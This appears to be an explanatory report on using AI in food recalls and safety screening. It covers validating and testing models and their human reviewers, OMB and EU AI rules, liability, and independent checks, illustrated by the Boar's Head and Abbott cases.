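The food industry already has a method for deciding how far to trust a safety measure, called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company lists the hazards in its process and identifies the steps where it must control them. For each of these critical control points, it sets a measurable limit, monitors whether the process stays within that limit, and decides in advance what to do if it doesn't. The company also verifies that the system is working and keeps records.

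Cooking ham is a typical control point. Holding the centre of the meat at 70°C for two minutes reduces *Listeria* about a millionfold. A company validates the step by showing that its oven achieves this even for the largest ham in the oven's coldest spot. It verifies the step by checking every day that the oven still does so and that the thermometer is accurate. The AI system on Patruno's ham line could have passed any test of its reasoning because the fault was in the sensor, and a hand-held thermometer would have exposed it.

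Validating a model is harder because patterns in complaints or swabs can change, whereas heat kills bacteria the same way every week. Willette Crawford, a consultant who helped write FDA's preventive food safety rules, said in IFT's *Beyond the AI Hype* that companies should test a model against known outcomes and keep reassessing it as conditions change. She also expects regulators to ask for records of overrides.

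Software that screens complaints might be required to catch at least 90% of reports describing a serious hazard. By a rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, a company needs about 3/*q* tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. That means 30 test reports of serious hazards for a limit of 90%, and 300 for 99%. Easy cases would prove little, so the set should include misspellings, vague symptoms and hazards that the company has never had.

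HACCP also covers food processed before anyone noticed a failure. If a thermometer fails its check, the company has to reconsider everything it cooked since the last good check. Similarly, if the screening software failed a test, the company would reread every complaint since the last successful one. With monthly tests, that could mean a month of complaints, and customers would already have eaten most of the fresh food involved, so weekly tests make more sense. Jeff Varcoe of the food company J.M. Smucker argues in IFT's *AI as an Early Warning System* that verification should happen after events such as maintenance or a shutdown instead of on a fixed schedule. For software, the events would include a new model version, a new supplier or a change in how customers submit complaints.

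Varcoe also wants companies to decide in advance what they will do at each step away from normal. This makes supervision easier, because the person on duty only has to decide whether a limit has been passed, and doesn't have to argue with the sales team about what to do.

### Testing the people as well as the model

Before the software can hold any products, the company should run it beside the existing process and compare the results. Participants in a workshop for the FSA Science Council suggested trials of at least six months for AI in abattoirs, with inspectors reviewing its decisions, followed by a gradual increase in autonomy. Staff should record their own decisions before seeing the software's, because otherwise agreement may only show that they copied it. Six months is too short to test how the software handles rare hazards. A company that has five serious incidents a year would see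 two or three in that time, far fewer than the 30 it needs.

Planted test cases can give reviewers practice and show whether they catch the software's mistakes. A tester adds an altered version of a real past complaint to the queue, or removes a production lot from the software's draft recall list, and records whether anyone notices. Some of the cases should be hazards that the software has marked as safe, since reviewers need practice questioning it when it raises no alarm. One person has to keep a list of the planted cases and step in before any of them leads to a recall of real food. The results will probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because invented errors tend to be more obvious than natural ones.

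The company should also review some of the records that the software did not flag. A purely random sample would catch few of the missed hazards. At the looser setting in the example, the model misses 100 hazards among 979,120 unflagged records, so 3,000 random records would contain 0.3 of them on average and take 250 hours to read. A sample of that size would reveal a complete breakdown, in which the model flagged nothing, but not a gradual decline. Reviewers would probably find more misses per hour among records that scored just below the threshold. When an outbreak occurs, staff can also check how the software scored the earliest complaints. A small random sample is still useful because the model can score a new hazard far below the threshold.

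In a mock recall, the company starts with a fictitious laboratory result and measures how long it takes to find and hold every affected lot. It should run some of these exercises on a Sunday night, with the usual manager unreachable and one deliberate error in the software's list. An exercise held on a weekday morning after a week's notice shows little about how staff would handle an unexpected recall.

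Logs help only if they record the software's proposals separately from people's decisions, as the FSA Science Council recommends. Workshop participants also wanted a record of who challenges the software and how often. If a reviewer has approved 500 recommendations in a row, the software may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Unlike the log, the reviewer's results on planted cases can show which is true.

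The person named to make a recall decision needs the authority to make it, or naming them mostly shows whom to blame. US rules already require a registered food plant's recall plan to assign responsibility for each step, as FDA reminded the industry in December 2025. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear it will prove right. It also cites Britain's 2020 school exams, when an algorithm lowered about 40% of pupils' grades and the regulator's outside advisers had no power to change it. A recall manager should be able to stop a shipment without asking the sales director, and should not be penalized if the hold proves unnecessary.

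The software will sometimes be down, possibly in the middle of a recall. When that happens, existing holds should stay in place. Complaints can go straight to people, with a fixed rule that puts any complaint mentioning a hospital or a baby first. Staff also need an up-to-date copy of the customer contacts and shipping records that they can open without the system. They will be slow at working this way if they haven't done it for a year. The FSA Science Council warns that essential skills may deteriorate, particularly in small organisations, so staff should run at least one mock recall a year with the AI switched off.

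## What does the law require of those who use AI in recalls?

No US law deals specifically with AI in food recalls. Federal agencies have to follow a White House memorandum on their own use of AI, while companies only have to follow the food safety and liability law that applies with or without AI. The planted test cases and random checks that would show whether people can supervise the software are therefore mostly voluntary. The European Union has a law on AI, but it imposes few requirements on recall software.

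### The White House memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. The current rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025. M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies on how to apply it to hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). No later memorandum is known to have replaced it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures.

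The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the", a decision can have more than one principal basis. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of "food safety mechanisms".

OMB doesn't define that phrase. The same list includes fire safety systems in buildings and traffic control, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase means equipment that physically keeps food safe, not software that ranks shipments. That reading would change less than it seems to, because the list is not exhaustive and the general definition covers human health and safety anyway. It would mainly spare an agency from explaining in writing why a food use isn't high-impact.

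The table shows what an agency has to do for high-impact AI, using a model that chooses food imports to sample as an example.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the model |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | The agency tests it under realistic conditions, even if a supplier keeps the code secret |
| Impact assessment | The agency records the model's purpose, data, benefits, costs and possible harms, and an official signs to accept the risk |
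| Independent review | Someone in the agency who didn't help to develop the model looks for gaps in the assessment |
| Monitoring | Staff keep testing it in case the imports or the model change |
| Training | Staff learn what a score means and when to doubt it |
| Human oversight and a fail-safe | People can step in and, where practicable, a breakdown doesn't release risky food |
| Appeal | Someone whom a decision harms can ask a person to review it |
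| Feedback | Users and, where appropriate, the public can comment on it |

These requirements are sensible, but none sets a minimum accuracy. FDA's model for harmful bacteria caught only about 43% of violations in its test. An agency could record that figure, note that staff also take samples for other reasons, accept the risk, and still comply in full. Accepting the risk might even be right, since the model does better than chance.

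The right of appeal also protects people only when FDA stops a shipment by mistake. The importer knows about the decision and has a reason to object, whereas someone who eats contaminated food that the model didn't flag doesn't know there was a decision to appeal.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place. After that they had to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't comply.

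### Ways around it

An agency can avoid all of these requirements by finding that its AI isn't high-impact. If the use is on OMB's list, an official must explain the finding in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who passes the explanation to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS's summaries were two sentences long.

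OPM's advice on hiring shows how such a finding might be reached. OPM says AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. It added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. The independent review matters because it gives the decision a justification separate from the AI output.

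Under a literal reading of OPM's test, a CDC investigator who reads an AI summary of 300 shopping receipts hasn't reviewed the supporting data, so the summary could still be a principal basis for naming a food. But an agency that counted every human approval as an independent review would find almost no high-impact AI. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to trust approval by itself, and under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Anex-Ries similarly objected to OPM's advice on the grounds that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without making the decision.

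A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. During an outbreak, for example, CDC could justify using a new traceback model before the independent review is finished if waiting would mean more illnesses. The officer has to put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found few waivers in use, possibly because a finding of "not high-impact" removes every requirement at once and involves less paperwork.

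Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB doesn't give a number for either limit. FDA's 2021 seafood pilot lasted about six months but ran at all 328 ports of entry, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether a similar one would qualify today. The exemption makes sense when a pilot only records predictions, because a bad prediction can't affect any food, but it is harder to defend when staff act on the predictions.

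M-25-21 doesn't treat software as AI if it follows only rules that people wrote, even if there are thousands of them. A logistic regression counts as AI even with only three inputs. The memorandum therefore doesn't cover PREDICT, which releases low-risk imports without human review. An agency could also avoid the requirements by replacing a model with handwritten rules, even if those rules miss more contaminated food.

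OMB also states in a footnote that the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. The memorandum doesn't bind food companies, and a patient can't use it to sue an agency that skipped a test. It doesn't cover state agencies either, although state and local staff did most of the shop checks in the ByHeart recall. It does cover a supplier's software if a federal agency uses it.

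### Import scores, complaint rankings and sales blocks

| System | AI under M-25-21? | Do the high-impact rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT's import score | No | No |
| FDA's sampling models | Yes | Arguably, though HHS hasn't labelled any food use high-impact |
| A federal agency's model for ranking food complaints | Yes | They should, if staff leave low-ranked complaints unread |
| The same model at a food company | Yes | No |
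| A retailer's sales block | No | No |

FDA's own figures are fairly strong evidence that its sampling models are high-impact. It counted 175 violating samples that staff took mainly on a model's recommendation, and "mainly" is hard to distinguish from "a principal basis". For food it samples, FDA could fairly reply that the model only leads to a test, and that the laboratory result is the basis for refusing the food. That reply doesn't work for food that staff pass over because of a low score, since no laboratory tests it. FDA would also find it awkward to argue that the models have no significant effect on safety, because it has claimed that they kept 13.6 million people from harm.

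For a complaint ranking, the answer depends on the complaint. If FDA staff read only the top 50 of 1,000, their own reading would be the basis for any action on those 50. For the other 950, the ranking would be the only basis for doing nothing, and nobody would have reviewed it independently. The model would therefore fail OPM's test as well as OMB's. OMB evidently had such cases in mind, because its definition of risk includes AI that "silently declines to take an action".

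HHS has treated comparable tools inconsistently. In 2024 it labelled one AI tool safety-impacting, the category that came before high-impact. Staff receive reports about the safety of children released from HHS care, and the tool recommended which ones to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 describes software that extracts data from the reports, but doesn't mention prioritising them. FedScoop found that HHS had decided this one was not high-impact. FDA has a model that sorts drug companies' reports of quality problems into low, medium and high risk. HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support* gives the model neither of the 2024 safety and rights labels, and describes the documentation of its data as only partly complete. If a low rating means that a report waits longer, HHS should have labelled the drug model safety-impacting, as it rightly did with the children's tool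 in 2024.

The memorandum does not cover the retailer's sales block, because a private company runs it and it follows a fixed rule. Even a federal shop, such as a military commissary, could use a fixed-rule block without any of these tests. If a supermarket replaced its block with an AI agent, the memorandum would not cover the agent either, because a private company would still run it. Whatever went wrong with Target's block in New Hampshire broke no federal rule on AI, though food law still applied.

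### What FDA and the Agriculture Department have shown

In September 2025, HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* committed FDA, CDC and the department's other divisions to meeting the April deadline or ceasing to use any high-impact tool that didn't comply. HHS still had to write its waiver procedure and its criteria for identifying high-impact uses. When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. HHS didn't reply and hadn't posted an updated inventory. A June copy of its inventory page still gave 29 January as its last review date.

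For food, the labels matter more than the deadline, because HHS had labelled no food use high-impact and so could have complied in full without testing any food model. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses across the government, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That department treats patients itself, so a larger share of its AI uses should be high-impact than of HHS's. But the shares are 59% and fewer than 1%, a gap that is hard to explain if both departments apply the same definition in the same way.

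The Agriculture Department, which includes FSIS, has published more about its process. Under the *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025), its chief AI officer reviews every use in the inventory to see whether it is high-impact. But the USDA Office of Inspector General found that those reviews were missing for all eight uses it checked and that the department had missed the April deadline for high-impact AI. Officials told the inspectors that they had not updated or written any AI policies, although the plan had promised a department-wide regulation in the autumn of 2025.

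Until the department hires an outside tester, Alvares wrote, it relies on "evidence and testimonials from AI product leads", so the people responsible for a product help decide whether it is safe enough. In March 2026 the department was still exploring a contract for outside testing. It has volunteers who try to get around an AI product's safeguards before release, and Alvares reported that they had found major problems that ordinary testing missed. The department promised the inspectors that it would require a standard impact assessment for every use by 30 September 2026. There is no known published confirmation that it has done so. Neither document covers FSIS separately.

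Some uses may never become public. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify certain common uses of off-the-shelf software together, and requires separate entries only for high-impact uses. If FSIS staff used an ordinary office chatbot to summarise consumer complaints, the inventory might not show it.

### What companies have to do

Most of a food company's recall duties come from food safety rules that don't mention AI. FDA requires registered plants to analyse their hazards. If a plant finds a hazard that needs a preventive control, such as cooking, it must also write a recall plan. The plan must explain how the company will notify its direct customers, warn the public when appropriate, check that the recall worked and dispose of the food. These rules have exceptions, including for very small businesses and for seafood plants that follow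 FDA's separate seafood rules.

A company may use AI for any of these steps, and the rules don't require it to test the AI. They require a plant to validate and verify a control such as cooking, but specifically exempt the recall plan from both. Software that controls an oven therefore faces stricter rules than software that lists the recalled lots. The exemption made more sense when a recall plan was a binder of telephone numbers. Requiring one mock recall a year, with an error planted in the software's list, would be a cheap improvement.

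Meat and poultry plants must also have written recall procedures, and theirs must specify how the plant will decide whether to recall a product. A plant that relies on a model's score for this decision should therefore describe how it uses the score, though no known FSIS rule explicitly requires this.

Companies also have to report dangerous food quickly, and AI makes it less clear when that duty begins. A plant registered with FDA must report to the agency's Reportable Food Registry within 24 hours of *determining* that a food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It doesn't have to report a problem it caused if it found the problem before shipping and then corrected it or destroyed the food. Infant formula has separate rules. A meat plant must give prompt notice once it "believes, or has reason to believe" that adulterated product has entered commerce.

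If software flags a lot at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the company could argue under FDA's wording that it hadn't determined anything until someone looked. A meat plant would have a weaker argument, because the alert itself might have given it reason to believe that the food was unsafe. How much weaker depends on how often the model's alerts are right. An alert that is right 4% of the time gives the plant reason to investigate, but hardly reason to believe that the food was unsafe. No known court decision addresses this, and a company would be unwise to rely on an untested argument and leave its most serious alerts unread over a weekend.

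### Who pays when someone falls ill

In most US states, a company that makes contaminated food is strictly liable for the harm it causes. A patient has to prove that the company's food was contaminated and caused the illness, but not that anyone was careless. The company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that it used the best AI model on the market or by blaming the model.

AI can still affect how much a company pays, because an alert that managers ignored could support a claim for punitive damages. This gives managers a bad reason to avoid software that keeps records. But a company without such software would probably have more outbreaks to pay for, so the incentive may not be strong.

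The rest of the supply chain is in a different position:

- Many states also hold shops and distributors strictly liable. Others protect a shop that sold a sealed product without any reason to suspect it, particularly if the patient can recover the money from the manufacturer. A shop would have trouble using that defence after it had received a recall notice, even if it had honestly relied on a sales block that failed.
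- A software supplier usually has no contract with the person who falls ill, and US courts disagree about whether software is a product to which strict liability applies. The patient might have to prove that the supplier was negligent. The food company could try to recover its losses from the supplier, but software contracts often cap them, sometimes at about what the customer paid for the service.

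The supplier may therefore bear little of the cost of an error that its software made in a hundred factories at once. A food company can negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm buying standard software has little power to do so.

Executives can also face criminal charges. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, even though he had told subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court held that an executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having intended it, unless he was powerless to stop it. No court is known to have applied this to AI, but delegating a safety task to software seems unlikely to protect an executive more than delegating it to a subordinate.

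### Recall software in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, on AI that it classes as high-risk. AI can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws. The list includes software that ranks emergency calls and software that helps to run the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't include food recalls, and food law isn't one of those product laws, so software that decides which food complaints a company reads first is not high-risk.

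The high-risk rules don't apply yet. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

A smaller duty, to disclose that a text is AI-generated, may matter sooner. Since August 2026, it has applied to anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, and a recall notice would probably count. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A company that has a manager check each notice against the laboratory report, as it should anyway, won't need to make the disclosure.

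EU food law requires much more of a company than the AI Act does. Under Article 19 of the General Food Law, a business must withdraw food it has "reason to believe" is unsafe, and even an unread alert could give it that reason. Shops must also help remove the food and pass on information. Under Article 14, if one item in a lot is unsafe, the business must presume the whole lot is unsafe unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest is unsafe. A low score from a model would probably not be enough, so letting software narrow a recall within a lot is legally risky.

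The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defect in recall software could then claim directly from its supplier without proving negligence. They would still have to show that the defect caused the illness, which could be difficult if a manager also approved the list. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, may presume that its product was defective. In the earlier example of the missing lot code, a patient in Germany might be able to sue both the milk powder company and the software supplier. A patient in the United States would have a good claim against the milk powder company but an uncertain one against the supplier.

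## Which independent checks can catch an error before people are harmed?

Courts can compensate people only after they have fallen ill. To prevent illness, somebody has to notice the software's mistake while the food is still in a warehouse or shop, using evidence that the mistake hasn't affected. The table lists the main checks that can provide such evidence, though the last three work only after people have fallen ill.

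| Check | What it can reveal | How fast it works | Does it use the same data as the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product test | Bacteria in the pieces that staff sampled | Days | Not unless the AI chose the samples |
| Swabs inside the plant | Bacteria that could get into later batches | Days | Not unless the AI chose where to swab |
| Government inspection | Dirty equipment, leaks, missing records | The same day, once an inspector arrives | Often, because AI may choose the plants and learn from past inspections |
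| Supplier audit | Whether a supplier's procedures and records look sound | Usually once a year | Usually, because auditors rely on the supplier's records |
| Hold | Nothing by itself, but it gives staff time to test | Minutes | Yes, if the AI triggers it |
| Case reports from doctors and laboratories | An unusual number of illnesses | Days to weeks | No |
| Genome matching | Patients who share a strain, even in different states | Weeks | No |
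| Interviews and receipts | Foods that the patients have in common | Days to weeks | Partly, if AI reads the receipts |

A product test prevents illness only if the food is held until the result comes back. Since 2013, plants have had to hold every lot of ready-to-eat meat that FSIS tests for *Listeria* until the result is negative. FSIS inspectors visit meat processing plants every working day, while FDA has to inspect high-risk food plants in the United States only once every three years and other plants once every five.

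Supplier audits are probably the weakest of the early checks, partly because suppliers usually pay for their own. In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, 96 points out of 100. Within days people began to fall ill with *Listeria* from its cantaloupes, and 33 died.

A model trained on inspection records has no data on food that was never inspected. *More than 167,000 pounds of meat were recalled* (PBS News, 2026) describes a September 2026 recall of beef, pork and goat meat that had skipped the required federal inspection and carried a false inspection sticker.

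Genome matching is the most independent check in the table. PulseNet, CDC's network of laboratories, compares bacteria from patients across the country, so it can link two people in different states regardless of the score a model gave the plant that made their food. But a match requires at least two patients, and weeks can pass before a laboratory has sequenced their samples.

### Three checks with one blind spot

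Suppose 10,000 lots are contaminated and a company relies on three checks, each of which misses 10% of them. Together, the checks miss 10 lots (0.1%) if their errors are independent, but up to 1,000 (10%) if the same weakness affects all three.

Even a small shared blind spot can greatly increase the number of missed lots. If 1% of the lots contain a hazard that none of the three checks can detect, such as botulism spores in a plant that tests only for *Salmonella*, the checks together miss about 107 lots instead of 10, even though each still misses 10% overall. A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce that only to 101, while a much worse check that misses 30% of lots but doesn't share the blind spot would reduce it to 32.

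A company can unintentionally use AI in a way that makes several checks miss the same problem. If it uses one model to choose which lots to test, which suppliers to audit and which complaints the manager reads, a low score means that all three checks are skipped. The simplest remedy is to choose some of the tests and audits without the model, either at random or on the advice of someone who hasn't seen its scores. Problems can also be missed if every warning has to go through one manager or mailbox.

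### Boar's Head: recorded violations, no action

The 2024 *Listeria* outbreak from Boar's Head deli meats killed 10 of the 61 people known to have fallen ill and put 60 in hospital. Their median age was 78, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025).

Inspectors recorded about 92 violations at the plant in Jarratt, Virginia, between January 2022 and August 2023, according to Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service. They recorded another 69 over the following year, according to Meat+Poultry. They found old meat residue on equipment, dripping condensation, mould and insects. Yet FSIS didn't suspend production until late July 2024, when it already knew of two deaths.

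FSIS had a chance to act in 2022, when its staff assessed the plant in depth. They warned that the violations could affect the safety of the plant's food if nobody dealt with them adequately, but concluded that "No follow up visit is necessary". Marler, who represents victims of food poisoning, quotes the assessment in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*.

FSIS also runs an algorithm every month to list plants with high rates of violations related to public health, and district offices use the list to help decide which plants need a closer review. FSIS didn't disclose in its review whether Jarratt had ever been on the list. Either staff didn't act on the warning in time, or the algorithm missed a plant with a great many violations. In both cases, the algorithm was not an independent check, because it used records that inspectors had already written.

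Laboratory testing didn't depend on those records, but there was too little of it. FSIS tested the plant's products once a month, the highest frequency in its routine programme, and never found the problem. If one pack in 100 contained *Listeria*, 12 random packs a year would have only an 11% chance of including a contaminated one. Even during the outbreak, FSIS took 81 samples over two days and all 20 product samples were negative. The only positive sample came from a pallet jack that travelled between the raw and ready-to-eat areas.

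Swabbing the plant therefore makes sense. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that from early 2027, FSIS inspectors will take four swabs inside the plant whenever they collect a ready-to-eat product sample. In July 2024, one of the 60 surface swabs at Jarratt was positive. At that rate, four swabs a month would have about a 55% chance of finding *Listeria monocytogenes*, the species that makes people ill, within a year. This estimate is based on only one positive swab, so the true chance could be much lower or higher. FSIS will also test for other *Listeria* species, which grow in the same conditions, so the swabs should reveal a dirty plant more often than the estimate suggests.

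The outbreak was discovered because people fell ill. *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands* (Marler, 2026) describes the notices that FSIS sent the company in late July, when the agency knew of 34 patients. On 26 July the company recalled about 207,500 pounds of meat, and four days later it expanded the recall to more than 7 million pounds. The final count was 61 patients. Many of the additional patients had probably eaten the meat before the recall, since listeriosis can take weeks to develop.

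FSIS published its plans for preventing a repeat in January 2025. Progress since then has been uneven.

| FSIS's plan | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for leaks, condensation, damaged floors and positive company tests | Inspectors had started by January 2025 |
| Take routine swabs inside plants | Pilot in three districts, with no published results. National programme due between January and March 2027 |
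| Add new data to the algorithm that lists high-risk plants | No known published result |
| Have an expert committee review the *Listeria* rules by 2026 | The Agriculture Department disbanded the committee in March 2025 |

The last entry comes from Unbreaking's *Food Safety*, a dated log of changes at federal agencies.

Boar's Head closed the plant in September 2024 and reopened it in February 2026. Virginia's inspectors used to inspect it for FSIS, but FSIS has taken the job back and planned closer monitoring for the first 90 days, according to Food Safety Magazine. In June 2026 Marler asked FSIS whether it had referred the case to the Justice Department. The 78 pages he received didn't contain an answer.

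### Abbott: a warning in the archive

In February 2021 a whistleblower complained about Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. An FDA employee "inadvertently archived" the email, which resurfaced only when a reporter asked for it in June 2022, according to CBS News' *FDA "inadvertently archived" complaint about Abbott infant formula plant, audit says*. Another whistleblower complaint, from October 2021, took nearly four months to reach the FDA's senior leaders.

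The HHS inspector general, whose office audits the department's agencies, investigated these delays. HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* reports that FDA began one inspection 102 days after it received a whistleblower complaint, partly because it had no deadlines for starting urgent inspections. According to Agri-Pulse, the auditors also concluded that FDA had met the inspection and recall requirements that applied to it. FDA would therefore have passed an audit limited to whether it had followed its procedures.

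Abbott stopped production at a plant and recalled infant formula in February 2022. CBS News attributes the deaths of two infants to *Cronobacter*, the bacterium behind the recall. The link to the plant's formula is less certain. Fortune (2024) reported that FDA had received two complaints about infants who drank the formula, one of whom had died, but that the formula samples tested negative. Investigators never found a genetic match between the infants' bacteria and the plant's.

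The plant had been making about 40% of the country's infant formula, so closing it contributed to a national shortage. If FDA had acted on the complaint in early 2021, Abbott might have been able to repair the plant in stages while other companies increased production. By February 2022 there was less room for a gradual solution. A late check can therefore cause harm even when it leads to the right decision, because it leaves only drastic options.

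An AI system that sorted the FDA's email might have flagged the complaint, or it might have filed it away as the employee did. Sending a copy to someone else with the authority to order an inspection would have protected against both mistakes.

By April 2026, HHS OIG had closed eight of its nine recommendations. FDA now reports regularly to its senior leaders on open whistleblower complaints and has trained more staff to handle them. It can pass consumer complaints to investigators while they are inside the plant, and it has procedures for starting urgent inspections on time. It has set up a group of investigators who work only on infant formula and other critical foods.

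The recommendation still open was for FDA to write procedures for using its power to require infant formula recalls. HHS OIG expected an update by 10 October 2026. So FDA didn't have those procedures when ByHeart's formula made infants ill in 2025, though ByHeart recalled its formula voluntarily.

### Fewer federal staff and more state inspections

Every check in the table needs staff, and the federal agencies have lost many of theirs. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to cut 3,500 jobs at FDA, about 20% of its workforce, according to Unbreaking. FDA later offered some laboratory scientists their jobs back. The cuts also affected the staff who booked inspectors' travel, and losing them can reduce inspections even if every inspector stays. By November, FDA's foreign food inspections had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, not counting the pandemic years.

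Staff shortages also affected the checks on laboratories. In April 2025 the FDA suspended a programme that verified the accuracy of tests for several contaminants, including *Cyclospora* in spinach. Such programmes are meant to catch mistakes that a laboratory makes on every sample, which everyone relying on its results could otherwise miss.

The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) lost 18% of its staff, more than 20,000 people, in the first half of 2025. That figure covers the whole department, so it doesn't show how many meat inspectors left. Before the losses, the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service had 8,403 permanent staff, 7,643 of them in the field, according to USDA.

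FDA is handing routine inspections to the states under a plan called BRIDGE (Better Regulatory Inspections for Dynamic Government Efficiency), but it will keep foreign, non-routine and high-risk inspections. It scheduled a trial for 2026 and full implementation over the following four years. The shift began in 2025 after a mass departure of employees, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026).

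The case for BRIDGE is good because state inspectors are closer to the plants and the FDA has far too few people for imports. States also have a decent record of catching problems that others missed. California's health department noticed the link to ByHeart, and Maryland found the *Listeria* in Boar's Head liverwurst.

The Jarratt plant is the obvious argument against BRIDGE, because state inspectors worked there under federal rules. Those inspectors recorded what they found, but the system failed when somebody had to decide that dozens of separate violations added up to a dangerous plant. BRIDGE will create many more such handovers between states and FDA, so it needs a clear rule about how many violations oblige FDA to step in.

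It also needs money. FSIS aims to pay half of what states spend on meat inspection, but its funding hasn't increased since 2020 and no longer covers half. States could end up subsidising food inspections for FDA as well, or doing fewer of them.

The handover to state inspectors may also affect the FDA model that predicts which domestic plants will fail an inspection. The model was trained on past inspections, and state inspectors may record violations differently, so FDA would have to test it again on the states' results. The agency is also working with universities and growers on models to predict illness from foods such as cantaloupe and leafy greens. These models could help a smaller staff choose where to inspect, but they can't replace the inspections that supply their data.

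### Counting illnesses and finding the food

FoodNet tracks illness in ten states or parts of states. Since July 2025 CDC has required it to monitor only two pathogens, *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*, down from eight. The six no longer required include *Listeria* and *Cyclospora*. CDC attributed the change to a gap between the programme's funding and its costs. Prabhukhot warns that health officials could be slower to recognise a rise in infections from the other six.

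The danger is real but easy to exaggerate, because PulseNet still compares *Listeria* from patients across the country, and Michigan, where officials raised the alarm over *Cyclospora* in 2026, was never part of FoodNet. The cut to FoodNet does more harm to long-term measurement. If companies and agencies adopt AI to prevent *Listeria* infections, researchers will need consistent infection counts over many years to find out whether it works, and FoodNet was one of the best sources.

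Secrecy can slow the checks that follow a recall. FDA treats a company's customer list as confidential commercial information, which it can share with state officials who have agreed to keep it confidential. In the ByHeart recall, states waited nearly a week for the full lists. Experts blamed bureaucratic hesitancy, according to Unbreaking. FDA has promised to share such information faster and could do so by getting the agreements signed before the next recall.

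Investigators also often fail to identify the food that caused an outbreak. *FDA investigated more than 30 outbreaks in 2025* (Beach, 2025) counted at least 33 outbreaks that year, with 921 patients. Thirteen of them, which made 339 people ill, remained unsolved, and Cibum's shorter list also has 13 unsolved outbreaks. The unsolved share was 39%, compared with 44% in Prabhukhot's data for late 2020 to mid-2025, so there is no sign yet that investigators have become worse at identifying the food. But neither figure includes undetected outbreaks, and an agency that looks for fewer outbreaks could appear to solve a larger share of them.

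An unsolved case can be worth keeping on file. FSIS investigators solved a *Listeria* outbreak linked to ready-to-eat meat and poultry after they had closed the investigation, according to Food Safety Magazine (2026). AI could help with this kind of work because software can easily compare each new sample and receipt with every old case, and a person can check any match before anyone recalls food.

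### Who audits recalls, and who audits the AI?

The June 2024 HHS audit of the Abbott case appears to be the latest full inspector-general audit of how a US agency handles food recalls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at food safety more broadly in January 2026. According to Unbreaking, GAO found that FDA had never done the legally required assessment of whether the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 had helped prevent foodborne illness. GAO made seven recommendations, including better systems for tracing products.

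No inspector-general report on Boar's Head is known to have come out. The Agriculture Department's inspector general opened an inquiry in October 2024 into how the department had handled the repeated violations (Henderson, 2024, *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*). President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Phyllis Fong, in January 2025. USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, lists only animal-fighting cases under "public safety". USDA OIG's *Audit Work Plan* for 2026 includes an audit of how FSIS enforces federal standards in state-inspected plants. That audit could answer some of the questions about Jarratt, and it would be useful to FDA before the agency hands more inspections to the states.

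Nobody is known to have audited AI used in food recalls. The Agriculture Department's inspectors examined its AI inventory and security approvals, but a system can be properly listed and approved and still miss *Listeria*. The White House memorandum requires an independent review only for high-impact AI, and HHS hasn't given that label to any food use. Inspectors general can't audit private companies' software. Private auditors who visit food plants often check that a company has practised a recall, but they generally don't have to test the model used to list the recalled lots.

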